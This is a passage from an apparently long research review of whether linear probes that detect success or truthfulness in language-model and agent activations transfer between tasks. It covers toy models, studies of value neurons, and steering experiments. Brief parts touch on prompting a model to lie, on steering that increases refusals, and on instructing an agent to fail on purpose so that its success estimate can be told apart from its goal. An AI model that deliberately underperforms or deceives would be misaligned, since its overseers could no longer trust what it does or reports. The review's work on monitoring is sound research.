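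Advani did not transfer a detector between the two benchmarks, because detection relies on words in one and app calls in the other. Within tau2-bench, moving the word-based classifiers between airline and retail reduced their AUROC to between 0.66 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain, the simplest classifier's AUROC recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83.

An activation probe doesn't have this format problem, since a model's activation vectors have the same length in every environment. But the two sets of runs have no model in common, so an experimenter would need to collect new runs.

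In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's behaviour depends more on the environment's tools and tasks than on the model. Their evidence is that a single map of which action can follow which, built from the runs of four models on tau2-bench, fitted all of those runs perfectly. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they also prove that such a map, before they remove rare transitions, always fits the runs used to build it.

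Some kinds of failure may still be common to many environments. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) sorted agents' errors into eight types and found that the mix varied by environment, but confirmation bias made up more than 10% of errors in every setting. In one example, an agent trained in ALFWorld and then given a search task kept sending nearly identical queries, received the same replies and failed. A probe that detected an agent sticking to a mistaken idea might therefore transfer quite widely, as long as the agent's activations reveal the mistake.

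### When a probe follows a mistaken history

A probe that measures how well a step fits the agent's history may score a wrong step above a right one. Suppose that, in the Django run from the first section, the agent repairs the ASCII class and then wrongly writes that no other class is affected. Submitting the code would fit this history but fail the task, because another class still needs repair. The agent could find the missing repair by searching the file again, but that would contradict what it wrote. The probe would therefore give the submission a higher score than the search.

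Kim, In and colleagues (*PAIR*, 2026) looked for this effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two tool-use benchmarks, GTA and ToolBench. Their probes predict whether a single step is correct, not whether the whole run succeeds. They had another model corrupt one earlier turn of each run, for example by misreading a tool's reply, and left the final turn unchanged. They trained linear probes on uncorrupted runs and tested them on both the original and corrupted versions. With corruption, the probes on hidden states lost much more AUROC than a probe on attention statistics, such as how much of the model's attention goes to earlier turns.

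On ToolBench, the hidden-state probes were less accurate when the error was further back. Their accuracy was about 85% to 90% when the error was in the turn just before the tested step, but 60% to 68% when it was seven or more turns back. If the probes were simply reacting to strange text nearby, one would expect accuracy to rise with distance. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model increasingly adopts the mistaken account as the run continues.

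A second test compared steps that continue an earlier error with steps that correct it. All three hidden-state probes scored at or below 0.5, so they tended to rate the steps that continued the error higher. The attention probe scored well above 0.5.

It's unclear how much this reversal shows, because the paper's main text and appendix describe the test differently. In the main text, both the wrong steps and the repairs follow a corrupted history, but in the appendix only the repairs do, and the wrong steps follow a clean one. If the appendix is right, a probe could fall below 0.5 just by giving lower scores after any corrupted history, even if it would score a repair higher than another mistake after the same corrupted history.

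The experimenters also gave Qwen the text of each step and recorded its activations as it processed that text, so Qwen did not choose the repairs itself. An agent that decides to repair an error has presumably noticed it, and its activations might be quite different.

*Claim Laundering* seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' finding, but the two studies used different layers. Its hidden-state probes distinguished phone actions that had worked from those that hadn't with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79, even when the agent always recorded success. These probes worked best at 55% to 75% of the network's depth, while Kim and colleagues took hidden states from the last layer or the last four layers.

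An experiment in *Claim Laundering* suggests why the choice of layer matters. It copied activations between paired runs of decider-4b, which has 32 layers, to find where each kind of information affects the decision. On phones, copying at layer 24 restored 60% of the effect of what the screen showed but only 25% of the effect of the false claim. At layer 30, it restored 62% of the claim's effect. A probe near the end of the network may therefore follow the agent's account of events, while one in the middle has better access to what happened. The choice of layer may not be the whole explanation, though, because the phone probes had false claims in their training data and the probes in the corruption tests did not.

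If probes do follow the history, their scores will depend on how often agents make mistakes and recover from them. Suppose a probe orders 90% of pairs correctly after clean histories but only 20% after corrupted ones, and that both runs in a pair always have the same kind of history. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83 in an environment where 10% of pairs have corrupted histories, and 0.55 where half do. Long bug repairs probably contain more mistakes and recoveries than short crafting tasks, so a probe could score much lower on them even if it detects the same thing in both. A success probe trained on final outcomes might be less vulnerable, since its training data can include runs in which the agent recovered and succeeded.

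Kim and colleagues also used their probes as rewards for training agents, which should show whether penalising repairs does harm. The results are mixed. On GTA, agents trained with a last-token probe succeeded on 13.7% of tasks, compared with 18.5% for agents rewarded only for the final outcome and 21.5% for agents trained with the attention probe. On ToolBench, the last-token probe did better than the attention probe, with 38.4% against 34.7%. Their combined method, which uses attention to correct the hidden-state score, did best on both, with 24.9% on GTA and 45.0% on ToolBench.

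The same paper reports transfer from GTA to HotpotQA, which it describes as applying the reward models without adapting them. The combined method ranked first of 16, and the hidden-state probes ranked in the middle. But some of the 16 methods have no reward model to transfer, so the comparison is probably between agents trained on GTA with each method and tested on HotpotQA. If so, the results show how well the agents' skills transfer, but don't show whether the probes can still identify a correct step.

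## Why a probe can fail to transfer even when a shared signal exists

Training a probe gives weight to any signal in the activations that separates success from failure in the source environment, including signals that may not work elsewhere. If the signals that work only in the source are stronger, the probe can transfer badly even though another signal is the same in every environment. A small mathematical model shows how large this effect can be.

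### One shared signal and one specific signal

Suppose that in environment e, the activations of successful runs scatter around a·s + b·v_e, and those of failed runs around −(a·s + b·v_e). The direction s is shared by all environments, while v_e is specific to e. In bug repair, v_e might reflect passing tests in the agent's context, and in shopping, it might reflect a basket that matches the request. The vectors s and v_e, for all e, are orthogonal and have length 1. Let a = 0.5 and b = 1, so the specific signal is twice as strong as the shared one, and let the noise have variance 1 in every direction.

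To get an AUROC, we need the separation d, which is the gap between the average scores of successes and failures, divided by the standard deviation of the noise along the probe. If we draw one success and one failure at random, the difference between their scores has a mean of d and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. With normally distributed noise, the success therefore scores higher with probability

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

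where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, prove a more general version, in which the noise can differ between directions.

With equal noise in all directions, the best native probe points along the line between the two class averages, a·s + b·v_e. This vector has length √(0.25 + 1) = 1.118, so the averages are 2.236 apart and

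native AUROC = Φ(2.236/1.414) = Φ(1.58) = 0.94

When the probe moves from environment A to environment B, its v_A part picks up only noise, and only its s part still separates successes from failures. The separation falls to 2a²/√(a² + b²) = 0.5/1.118 = 0.447, which gives

transferred AUROC = Φ(0.447/1.414) = Φ(0.316) = 0.62

The cosine between the two native probes is a²/(a² + b²) = 0.2. In this model, the transferred separation is always the native separation times the cosine, here 2.236 × 0.2 = 0.447.

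A probe that used only s would have a separation of 1 and an AUROC of 0.76 in every environment. Training in a single environment doesn't produce this probe, because the native probe predicts much better there. An experimenter who saw only the transfer AUROC of 0.62 would underestimate how much the two environments have in common.

### When a specific signal changes sign

The same feature can also predict success in one environment and failure in another, as run length may for bug repair and mathematics. Suppose successes in B scatter around a·s − b·v_A. The separation along the probe from A is then 2(a² − b²)/√(a² + b²) = −1.34, and the AUROC is 0.17. The shared signal is as strong as before, so a probe along s would still have an AUROC of 0.76.

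The transferred score can drop below 0.5 even when the reversed feature is weaker in B than in A. If the feature has strength c in B, this happens when b·c exceeds a². With the numbers above, c must be greater than 0.25, a quarter of the feature's strength in A.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a reversal like this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, using single statements rather than agent runs. They prompted Llama-3.3-70B to pretend to be a dishonest person and followed the prompt with true or false statements. True statements went against the user's request, so they were labelled as lies. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. We know which feature changed sign here, but we would have to guess if a probe scored 0.28 between two agent environments.

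### What joint training adds and what it can hide

A probe trained on equal amounts of data from n environments points along the average of their native directions. The shared parts reinforce one another, while the specific parts are at right angles, so their combined length shrinks from b to b/√n. In a new environment the separation is

d = 2a²/√(a² + b²/n)

With ten training environments, d is 0.5/√0.35 = 0.845 and the AUROC is 0.725. The AUROC would be 0.68 with three environments and 0.75 with 41, and it cannot exceed 0.76 however many are used. Collecting more runs from the same environments would not raise the AUROC, because the number of environments stays the same.

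| Probe | AUROC in its training environments | AUROC in a new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one environment | 0.943 | 0.624 |
| Trained jointly on ten | 0.799 | 0.725 |
| Shared direction alone | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| Trained jointly on ten, with no shared signal (a = 0) | 0.673 | 0.500 |

In the last row, the environments share no signal, but the joint probe still scores well above chance in all ten because it contains a piece of each environment's specific signal. If the specific signals were four times as strong, it would score 0.96 in all ten and still 0.50 in an eleventh. Any test for a shared signal therefore has to keep the target environment out of the training data.

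The choice of training environments can matter more than their number. Training on A together with the reversed environment B cancels v_A exactly and leaves only s, so two environments are enough to reach 0.76. For agents, this would mean looking for environments in which an obvious cue, such as a long run, predicts the opposite of what it usually does.

### The case for separate directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) make the strongest published case against a shared signal in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained linear probes on Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether each model's own answers were correct. The seven single-turn datasets covered general knowledge, biology, reading comprehension and arithmetic. The probes transferred fairly well between general knowledge datasets but badly between most other pairs. Most pairs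 of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with lower similarity tended to lose more AUROC (r = 0.59). They conclude that models have several "geometries of truth" that are "irreconcilable".

The cosines don't support such a strong conclusion. The paper calls values below 0.5 near-orthogonal, but in the model above, a cosine of 0.5 would give a transferred AUROC of 0.79 when the native AUROC is 0.94. Even a cosine of 0.2 is consistent with a shared direction that has an AUROC of 0.76 in every environment.

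Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which set most of their weights to zero, and found that probes for different tasks mostly used different neurons (entries in the activation vector). But if several neurons carry the same information, a sparse probe may use almost any of them. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, selected the 20 most useful neurons separately in each split of the same dataset, and only four appeared in every split. A small overlap between tasks is therefore not good evidence that their signals differ.

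Another test combined the six other probes into a probe for the seventh task. Even with weights fitted on labelled data from that task, the combination did worse than the native probe. This shows that each task has some signal of its own, but doesn't rule out a shared one. In the model above, the best combination of six other probes scores 0.71 in the seventh environment, compared with 0.94 for the native probe.

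Azizian and colleagues then added up the weights of all seven probes. The sum did about as well as a probe trained on all seven datasets together, and only slightly worse than the native probes. They take this to confirm that the directions are nearly at right angles, because overlapping probes would interfere with one another. I don't think this follows, because probes with positive cosines would reinforce one another, and seven identical probes would add up to the same probe.

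The sum does show that a single probe can hold several task-specific signals with little loss in score. If noise were equal in all directions, adding seven purely task-specific probes that each score 0.92 would produce one that scores only 0.70. Activations from one task probably vary little along the directions that matter for the others, so the extra weights barely lower the score. This makes the warning about joint training more serious, because a joint probe could nearly match every native probe without containing any shared signal.

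The paper's figures suggest that some signal transfers between tasks. In a test of how to set thresholds safely, probes trained on six tasks accepted 52% of the right answers and 34% of the wrong ones on the task left out, averaged over tasks. With thresholds calibrated on the training tasks, they accepted 56% and 25%. A yes-or-no verdict with those rates has an AUROC of (1 + 0.56 − 0.25)/2 = 0.66. That is far below a good probe trained on the task itself, but well above the 0.50 we would expect if the tasks had nothing in common.

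### Why ordinary cosines can mislead

Lee and colleagues found even lower cosines between probes, about 0.12. They used models with seven or eight billion parameters and three datasets of correct and hallucinated responses. Each probe was the direction between the two class averages in one dataset. They call these directions nearly orthogonal, but 0.12 is well above chance, because two random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.01 in size.

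These directions had an average AUROC of 0.83 on their own datasets. If the noise were equal in all directions, a cosine of 0.12 between them would give a transferred AUROC of 0.55, but a shared direction could still score 0.63 on every dataset. Lee and colleagues suggest that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. The cosine alone isn't enough to tell whether that is the case or whether each direction mixes a weak shared signal with quirks of its dataset.

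The noise actually varies by direction, and this can make cosines almost meaningless. Suppose that activations in the target have only two coordinates. Successes and failures differ by 2 on the first, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. They don't differ on the second, where the standard deviation is 0.1. One probe has weights (1, 3) and another has (1, −3). Their cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they point in nearly opposite directions. But both have a separation of 2/√(1 + 9 × 0.01) = 1.92 and an AUROC of 0.91, because the coordinate on which their weights differ hardly varies.

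The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this by weighting each direction by how much the target's activations vary along it. For probes u and w, and the covariance matrix Σ of the target's activations, it is

uᵀΣw / √(uᵀΣu · wᵀΣw)

In the example, the first coordinate has a total variance of 2 (1 from the noise and 1 from the gap between the classes), and the second has a total variance of 0.01. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore (2 − 0.09)/(2 + 0.09) = 0.91, which reflects how similarly the two probes rank the target's examples.

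In Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues' study, the ordinary cosine was close to zero for most pairs of datasets, including a pair where the transferred probe scored 0.99. Across all pairs, the ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in transferred AUROC, while the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98%. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte repeated the comparison under eight conditions, which varied the model, layer and type of task. The ordinary cosine explained 6% to 72% of the variation, and the Mahalanobis cosine explained at least 93%.

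This is a good reason not to infer separate signals from low ordinary cosines, but it doesn't show that a shared signal exists. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte prove that for balanced classes with normally distributed scores, the Mahalanobis cosine and the transferred AUROC both follow from the same separation, so they must agree closely. Calculating the cosine also requires labelled data from the target to train a native probe, and an experimenter with those labels could measure the AUROC directly.

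The relation may also be weaker for agents. It weakens when one outcome is much rarer than the other or when even the best probe separates the classes poorly, and both conditions are common in agent environments. It also weakens when the probe's direction is the difference between the two class averages.

High cosines need the same caution as low ones, as the directions for different kinds of failure in ALFWorld showed earlier.

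### Joint training on real datasets

*The Confidence Manifold* gives the most striking evidence for joint training. It tested whether a model's activations distinguish correct from incorrect answers supplied by the experimenters. The targets were SciQ (school science), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (checking factual claims). For each target, it compared a probe trained only on TruthfulQA, the dataset of common misconceptions, with one trained on TruthfulQA and the other two datasets. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three targets. The native scores come from a slightly larger version of the probe.

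| Model | Native | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on three other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.677 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.704 | 0.501 | 0.538 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.728 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.870 | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.898 | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.901 | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.912 | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.934 | 0.660 | 0.905 |

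The gains are large for the five newer models and small for the GPT-2 family. The newer models are both larger and trained to follow instructions, so we can't tell which difference matters.

For Qwen2 7B, the gain is too large for the simple model to explain. A native AUROC of 0.934 and a transferred one of 0.660 imply a cosine of 0.27. Training on three datasets should then raise the score to about 0.72, and even the shared direction alone would reach only 0.78. The actual score is 0.905, probably because SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER resemble one another more than they resemble TruthfulQA. The two added datasets may have helped because they resemble the target, and a probe trained on just one of them might have done nearly as well.

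The untrained baseline supports the same conclusion. When Qwen2 7B was asked whether an answer was correct, its probability of "Yes" had an average AUROC of 0.936 on these three datasets, slightly higher than the joint probe's. On TruthfulQA the AUROC was 0.477, because the model is confident in the misconceptions that dataset tests. So the signal the three datasets share may be little more than the model's ordinary confidence. A better test would be to train a probe on those three datasets and evaluate it on TruthfulQA.

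The same paper found that a probe can also transfer poorly because it fails to locate its own direction. It compressed Qwen2 7B's activations from 3,584 numbers to five, chosen for how closely they varied with the labels in the training data. The probe trained on TruthfulQA then improved from 0.50 to 0.64 on SciQ, from 0.47 to 0.61 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.69 to 0.79 on FEVER.

The simple model shows how estimation error could cause this. If an experimenter estimates the class averages from 1,000 examples with 3,584 dimensions, small errors in each dimension add up to a random vector longer than the true signal. This lowers the native AUROC from 0.94 to 0.79 and the transferred AUROC from 0.62 to 0.56. More examples from the same environment reduce this error, but not the effect of environment-specific signals.

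### Many datasets with few examples each

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, had already made a larger-scale case for diverse training data. They collected 49 datasets covering 17 types of task, trained probes on 41, and tested them on the other eight, which came from three types left out of training (short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion). A probe trained only on TruthfulQA classified 82% of examples correctly on TruthfulQA but only 54% on the eight test datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Training on the 41 datasets raised accuracy on the test datasets to about 70% for LLaMA2-7b-chat, and the best probe for Mistral-7b reached 77%.

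Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added types of task, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. The simple model predicts this pattern because adding environments cancels out the signals specific to each one, while adding examples from the same environments doesn't.

Their results also show how much a joint probe can rely on dataset-specific signals. On XSum, a set of news summaries, a probe trained on the 41 datasets and one other set of news summaries classified 66% of examples correctly. Training on all 49 datasets, including XSum, raised the figure to 90%. Taken alone, the 90% would greatly overstate how much XSum shares with the other datasets.

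The 70% accuracy on unseen types of task is better evidence, although it doesn't show that the shared signal is truth. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write convincing false answers for many of the datasets that lacked them. If the correct answers came from people and the false ones from GPT-4, a probe could transfer by detecting a difference in style. The probes were also only modestly more accurate than the model's own judgments of the answers. For LLaMA2-7b-chat, the best probe reached 70.5% and the model's own judgments 64.8%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures were 73.9% and 72.7%.

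### General and specific directions in one model

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue that models have general truth directions, directions specific to one kind of truth, and many that work for some kinds but not others. They used five types of true and false statements: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethical judgments. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four but mostly failed on sycophantic lies, where the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all the types of data together did well on every type, which the researchers take as proof that a general direction exists.

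Most of those scores come from types of data that were also in training, so they don't prove this. The joint probe also did about as well as the best single-type probe on three existing deception benchmarks that seem to have been left out of its training. These benchmarks are a more relevant test, but since a probe trained on one type did about as well, it isn't clear what the joint training added.

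The transfer between the five types may be partly due to how the experimenters made the data. For four of the types, the same language model wrote the true claims and then made them false with the same few kinds of edit, such as adding "not" or changing a number. A probe that detected traces of these edits could work on all four. The experimenters varied the edits and filtered the results by hand to reduce this risk.

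The evidence for directions specific to one type of statement is stronger. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a probe on all the types together, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this several times. They did the same for groups of similar types. Probes then trained on a single type still worked well on that type but were close to chance on the others. So the activations contain information about truth that helps with only one type of statement.

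The first five directions from the joint stage all worked across the different types, but they may not be five general signals. The method can leave part of a signal behind after each removal, and each direction could be a mixture of specific signals. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues suggest such a mixture as one explanation for why adding their general direction to the activations did not make the model's answers more accurate.

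They also erased all the linear information about one type of truth and retrained the probes. The new probes still worked perfectly on their own types, but each transferred to only some of the others. This suggests that some signals are shared by a few types but not all. A model with one shared signal and one signal specific to each environment is therefore too simple, as the results from *The Confidence Manifold* also suggest.

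### The shared part can change

How much two tasks share also depends on the prompt and on how the model was trained. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) applied probes trained on arithmetic statements to factual ones. One of these probes transferred only weakly when the statements came without instructions, but the same kind of probe reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt asked the model to assess whether the statements were true. The instructions did not help with harder tasks. Nor do such instructions guarantee transfer, since the code probes of Campos and colleagues lost much of their signal even though the prompt asked for a verdict.

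Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues compared Llama models before and after they were trained as chat assistants. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original 70B model, but 0.62 in the chat version. In Qwen models, the difference appeared only with a heavier penalty on large weights. Further training on agent tasks might also increase or decrease the signal two environments share, so results from one version of a model may not hold for the next.

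A probe trained on prewritten text can also fail on text the model wrote itself. Lee and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activations for prewritten answers to TruthfulQA. When they tested it on answers the model had generated, the AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.48. *The Confidence Manifold*, the study by Liu and colleagues, and much of *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also rely on prewritten answers. A success probe for agents always reads activations from the model's own actions, so the numbers from these studies are a poor guide to how well agent probes would transfer.

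### Which reading fits better

On single-turn questions, probes trained on several tasks usually score above chance on a new one, even in the data from Azizian and colleagues. They should score around chance if every task had a completely separate direction. Probes trained on the new task itself nearly always do better still, so there must also be task-specific signals. I think a mixture of shared and task-specific signals fits the evidence best, although the shared part could be confidence, writing style or question difficulty rather than a general representation of being right.

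For agents, the question will stay open until someone tests success probes in environments unlike the ones they were trained on. Using the simple model's numbers, a probe trained on seven environments would score 0.71 in an eighth, while probes trained on only one would score 0.62. A few hundred successes and failures in the eighth environment should be enough to detect that difference. The test would have to compare runs of the same task, because training on several environments together strengthens any signal they share, including one for task difficulty.

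## From a shared signal to claims about use and goals

Suppose a success probe trained on bug repair also ranks shopping runs well, even among runs of the same task. This result alone would not show that the agent keeps track of how well it is doing in every environment, or that it wants to succeed in all of them. Those conclusions involve four separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
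|---|---|
| Success is readable in both environments | Native probes beat simple baselines in each |
| The same direction carries it in both | A frozen probe transfers, and shared cues such as task difficulty don't explain why |
| The model uses that direction when it acts | Changing activations along it changes the agent's choices in both environments, in the way a changed estimate of success should |
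| The model pursues success as a general goal | In many environments, the agent chooses actions because they make success more likely, even when habit favours something else |

Transfer alone supports a shared direction at most. A probe's score depends on the activations h and the labels, but not on what later layers do with h. Suppose the later layers read h only through a matrix M, and Mw = 0, where w is the probe's direction. Adding any multiple of w to h then leaves Mh unchanged, so it can't affect what the model does. Another model could have the same early layers but later ones that respond strongly to w. Replaying the same recorded runs through both models would give the probe the same AUROC in each.

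Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, found a signal that transfers but gives little control over behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B answered medical exam questions in a single turn, and a probe detected wrong attempts at questions the model usually gets right. On science and mathematics questions, the transferred probe had a balanced accuracy of 61.4%, compared with 70.0% for one trained on those questions. Liu then tried 29 ways of pushing the activations along fixed directions to correct the medical answers, but accuracy hardly changed.

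The model might still use the signal as a sign of failure when deciding whether to check its work, and strengthening that sign wouldn't repair the reasoning. Erasing the signal did lower accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing random directions had almost no effect. But most of the erased direction overlaps with a general difference between right and wrong answers, so Liu suggests that the erasure also removed information the model needed to answer. A much larger effect found in mathematics is ambiguous in the same way.

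### Neurons that predict expected success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of an activation vector that predict whether a model will answer correctly. Their evidence comes from single-turn tasks, mostly mathematics. A small neural network reads one layer's activations and makes a prediction V at every token. Training pulls each prediction towards the next one, and the last prediction towards the outcome r, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It minimises

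(r − V_T)² + Σ (γV_t − V_{t−1})²

where T is the last token and γ is 0.99999, or practically 1.

The experimenters then rank the numbers in the activation vector by the size of their weights in the network, and discard the lowest-ranked. The network predicts about as well from fewer than 1% of the numbers as from all of them. Xu and colleagues call the remaining numbers "value neurons", by analogy with brain cells that represent how valuable something is.

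Before the model starts its answer, the predictions are only moderately good, with an average AUROC of 0.67 over four models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.62 for question length. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length does better on both benchmarks. The 0.67 is slightly inflated because it comes from whichever pruning level worked best. At the end of the answer, the AUROC is mostly above 0.8. The experiments sample one answer per question, so question difficulty could explain much of this signal.

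Value neurons are in fairly similar positions in related models. Xu and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-7B with two versions of it that other developers had trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. When they kept the top 1% of numbers, the original model shared about 45% of its value neurons with each trained version, compared with about 1% for random selection. The positions also overlap more than expected by chance between GSM8K, MATH500 (500 problems from MATH) and ARC, a set of school science questions.

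Two probes that rely on the same positions may not share a direction, because they could weight those positions with opposite signs. Applying a trained probe to another dataset tests this more directly. A value probe trained on MATH500 with Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.692 on GSM8K, compared with 0.661 for question length and 0.640 for the model's stated confidence. The probe did only slightly better than question length, and both datasets consist of math problems.

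Xu and colleagues also trained a probe to predict how much each paragraph of reasoning raises or lowers the chance of success. They had the model write four candidates for each paragraph and kept the one the probe scored highest. On MATH500, this raised average accuracy over three models to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing candidates at random. A search procedure can therefore use the signal to improve accuracy, but the result doesn't show that the model uses it when it writes without help.

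### Lost self-evaluation or general damage?

Xu and colleagues tested whether the model depends on its value neurons by setting the top 1% of them to zero, one layer at a time. The model, one of the reinforcement-trained versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, normally solves 75.2% of MATH500. The table gives its accuracy in percent after each intervention.

| Numbers set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
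|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0 | 13.6 | 29.4 | 1.2 |
| Random choice | 77.0 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Chosen by a probe for the next token | 76.4 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 75.2 |
| Largest weights | 74.6 | 61.6 | 75.4 | 75.0 |
| Chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 74.8 | 48.2 | 67.0 | 73.4 |

The value neurons clearly matter, since targeting them lowered accuracy by 38.2 points. Further controls in layer 2 targeted numbers that other researchers had found to be unusually large or influential, and the most damaging of these controls lowered accuracy by 9.4 points.

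Their role is less clear. A model that lost only its estimate of success might check its work at the wrong times or give up too early, but it should still solve many easy problems on the first attempt. An accuracy of 1.2% looks more like a general breakdown. Reading the model's answers would show whether they were still coherent.

Xu and colleagues' main argument against general damage is that the model could still recall facts. They zeroed the layer 2 value neurons again and tested the model on five benchmarks, including two that test factual recall, EntityQuestions and PopQA.

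| | MATH500 | GSM8K | ARC | EntityQuestions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 75.2 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 27.2 | 42.6 |
| Accuracy after | 37.0 | 52.8 | 66.2 | 24.2 | 46.2 |
| Share kept | 49% | 57% | 81% | 89% | 108% |

Answer length could explain this pattern. Suppose that zeroing the value neurons gives each token a 0.2% chance of derailing the answer. A 10-token answer then has a 98% chance of avoiding this (0.998¹⁰), but a 500-token answer has only a 37% chance (0.998⁵⁰⁰). Competition problems probably need the longest answers and factual questions the shortest, and the losses follow roughly that order. Comparing long and short answers to the same kind of question would test this explanation.

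The fact that recall was spared also counts somewhat against a *general* success estimate. A model can succeed or fail at recalling a fact, so a general estimate should cover recall too. But the estimate may have little influence on recall, since a short answer leaves the model few decisions to make.

Setting a neuron's activation to zero can itself cause damage if its usual value is far from zero. A gentler test would replace each value neuron's activation with its average, or raise and lower it within its normal range. If these neurons carry an estimate of success that the model uses, lowering their activations should make the model check its work and change its approach more often, and raising them should do the opposite. Xu and colleagues describe their interventions as preliminary, and note that different samples of answers may select different neurons and that the selected neurons may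 overlap with those that have large activations. So the experiment shows that the model needs these activations for long reasoning, but not that it needs them as an estimate of success.

### Steering a direction and removing it

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations, which is called steering. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026), researchers trained models in an emotionally neutral maze and extracted one direction for rewarded paths and another for punished ones. Steering with the punishment direction on unrelated tasks made the models backtrack excessively, refuse more and express uncertainty. The reward direction had the opposite effects. The paper interprets the two directions as opposite ends of one estimate of how well things are going relative to the model's goals.

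This comes closer to showing use than a transferred probe does, because adding a direction found in one environment changes behaviour elsewhere in roughly the way an estimate of success should. But it shows only that the model *can* respond to the direction. Removal experiments are needed to test whether the model normally depends on it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two interventions in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*. Their agents moved through a text maze in which an unavoidable wind would carry them to a tile worth either +15 or −15 points. In some runs, a message announced the destination three steps in advance. The researchers found a direction that separates good outcomes from bad ones. This differs slightly from success at a task, but it raises the same question of whether the agent uses the direction.

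The direction transferred well between two ways of reporting the outcome. For Qwen3-4B, a probe trained on reports such as "+15" had an AUROC of 0.670 on such reports and 0.648 on sentences describing the change in score. Steering the agent with this direction, at about the strength a bad announcement produces, changed 3.8% of its actions, while random directions changed at most 1%.

Removal had much less effect. Qwen3-4B acts differently after a good announcement than after a bad one, and Li and colleagues measured the distance between its two sets of action probabilities, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Removing the direction at three layers reduced the distance from 0.239 to 0.235, or by about 2%. So a direction can transfer and respond to steering even though the model's normal behaviour hardly depends on it at the places tested. (The agent might still use it elsewhere, because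 the experimenters intervened only at the last token, and later layers could recover the announcement from earlier tokens.)

Removing the direction had a larger effect after reinforcement learning in a maze, reducing the distance from 0.113 to 0.091, or by 19%. The percentage rose partly because the starting distance was smaller, but the absolute reduction also grew about fivefold. The direction also became much better at predicting how many points the agent would still collect. These results come from one training run of one model, but they suggest that training an agent on rewards can make it depend more on a signal it already has.

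No published study seems to have tested the effect of removing a success direction that transfers between two agent environments. A convincing test would remove a direction learned from bug repair while the same agent shops. If the agent could still read the page and choose products, but no longer returned to the search page after choosing a shoe in the wrong colour, that would be evidence of general self-evaluation. A matching effect from steering would strengthen that evidence.

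### Estimating success without wanting it

Even an agent that evaluates itself in this way might not have success as a goal, just as a chess commentator can estimate a player's chances without caring who wins. Language models can also learn to estimate success from predicting text, whatever their goals. Much of their training text contains code followed by error messages, or solutions followed by corrections, and a model that represents whether the code works can better predict what comes next.

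Two of the studies suggest that such signals exist before training on rewards. Xu and colleagues found many of the same value neurons in Qwen-2.5-7B before reinforcement learning, and the maze study's steering effects also appear in models never trained in the maze. A success signal by itself is therefore poor evidence that training has given a model a goal. Li and colleagues' finding that dependence on the signal increases after training is more relevant.

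Telling an agent to fail on purpose could help separate its estimate of success from its goal, and would give better evidence about goals than another transfer score. If the agent left the bug in place and the probe correctly predicted that the tests would fail, the agent would have an accurate estimate of success while working against success. If the probe's score rose instead, the probe's direction would be tracking whether the agent was following its instructions.

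### Goals in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues examined goals more directly in the grid study mentioned in the first section. GPT-OSS-20B moved one square at a time through grids between 7 × 7 and 15 × 15, with a full view of the walls and the target. Its moves became less efficient as the grids grew and the walls became denser. But rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and target, made no significant difference, as one would expect if the agent was responding to the task rather than to the look of particular grids.

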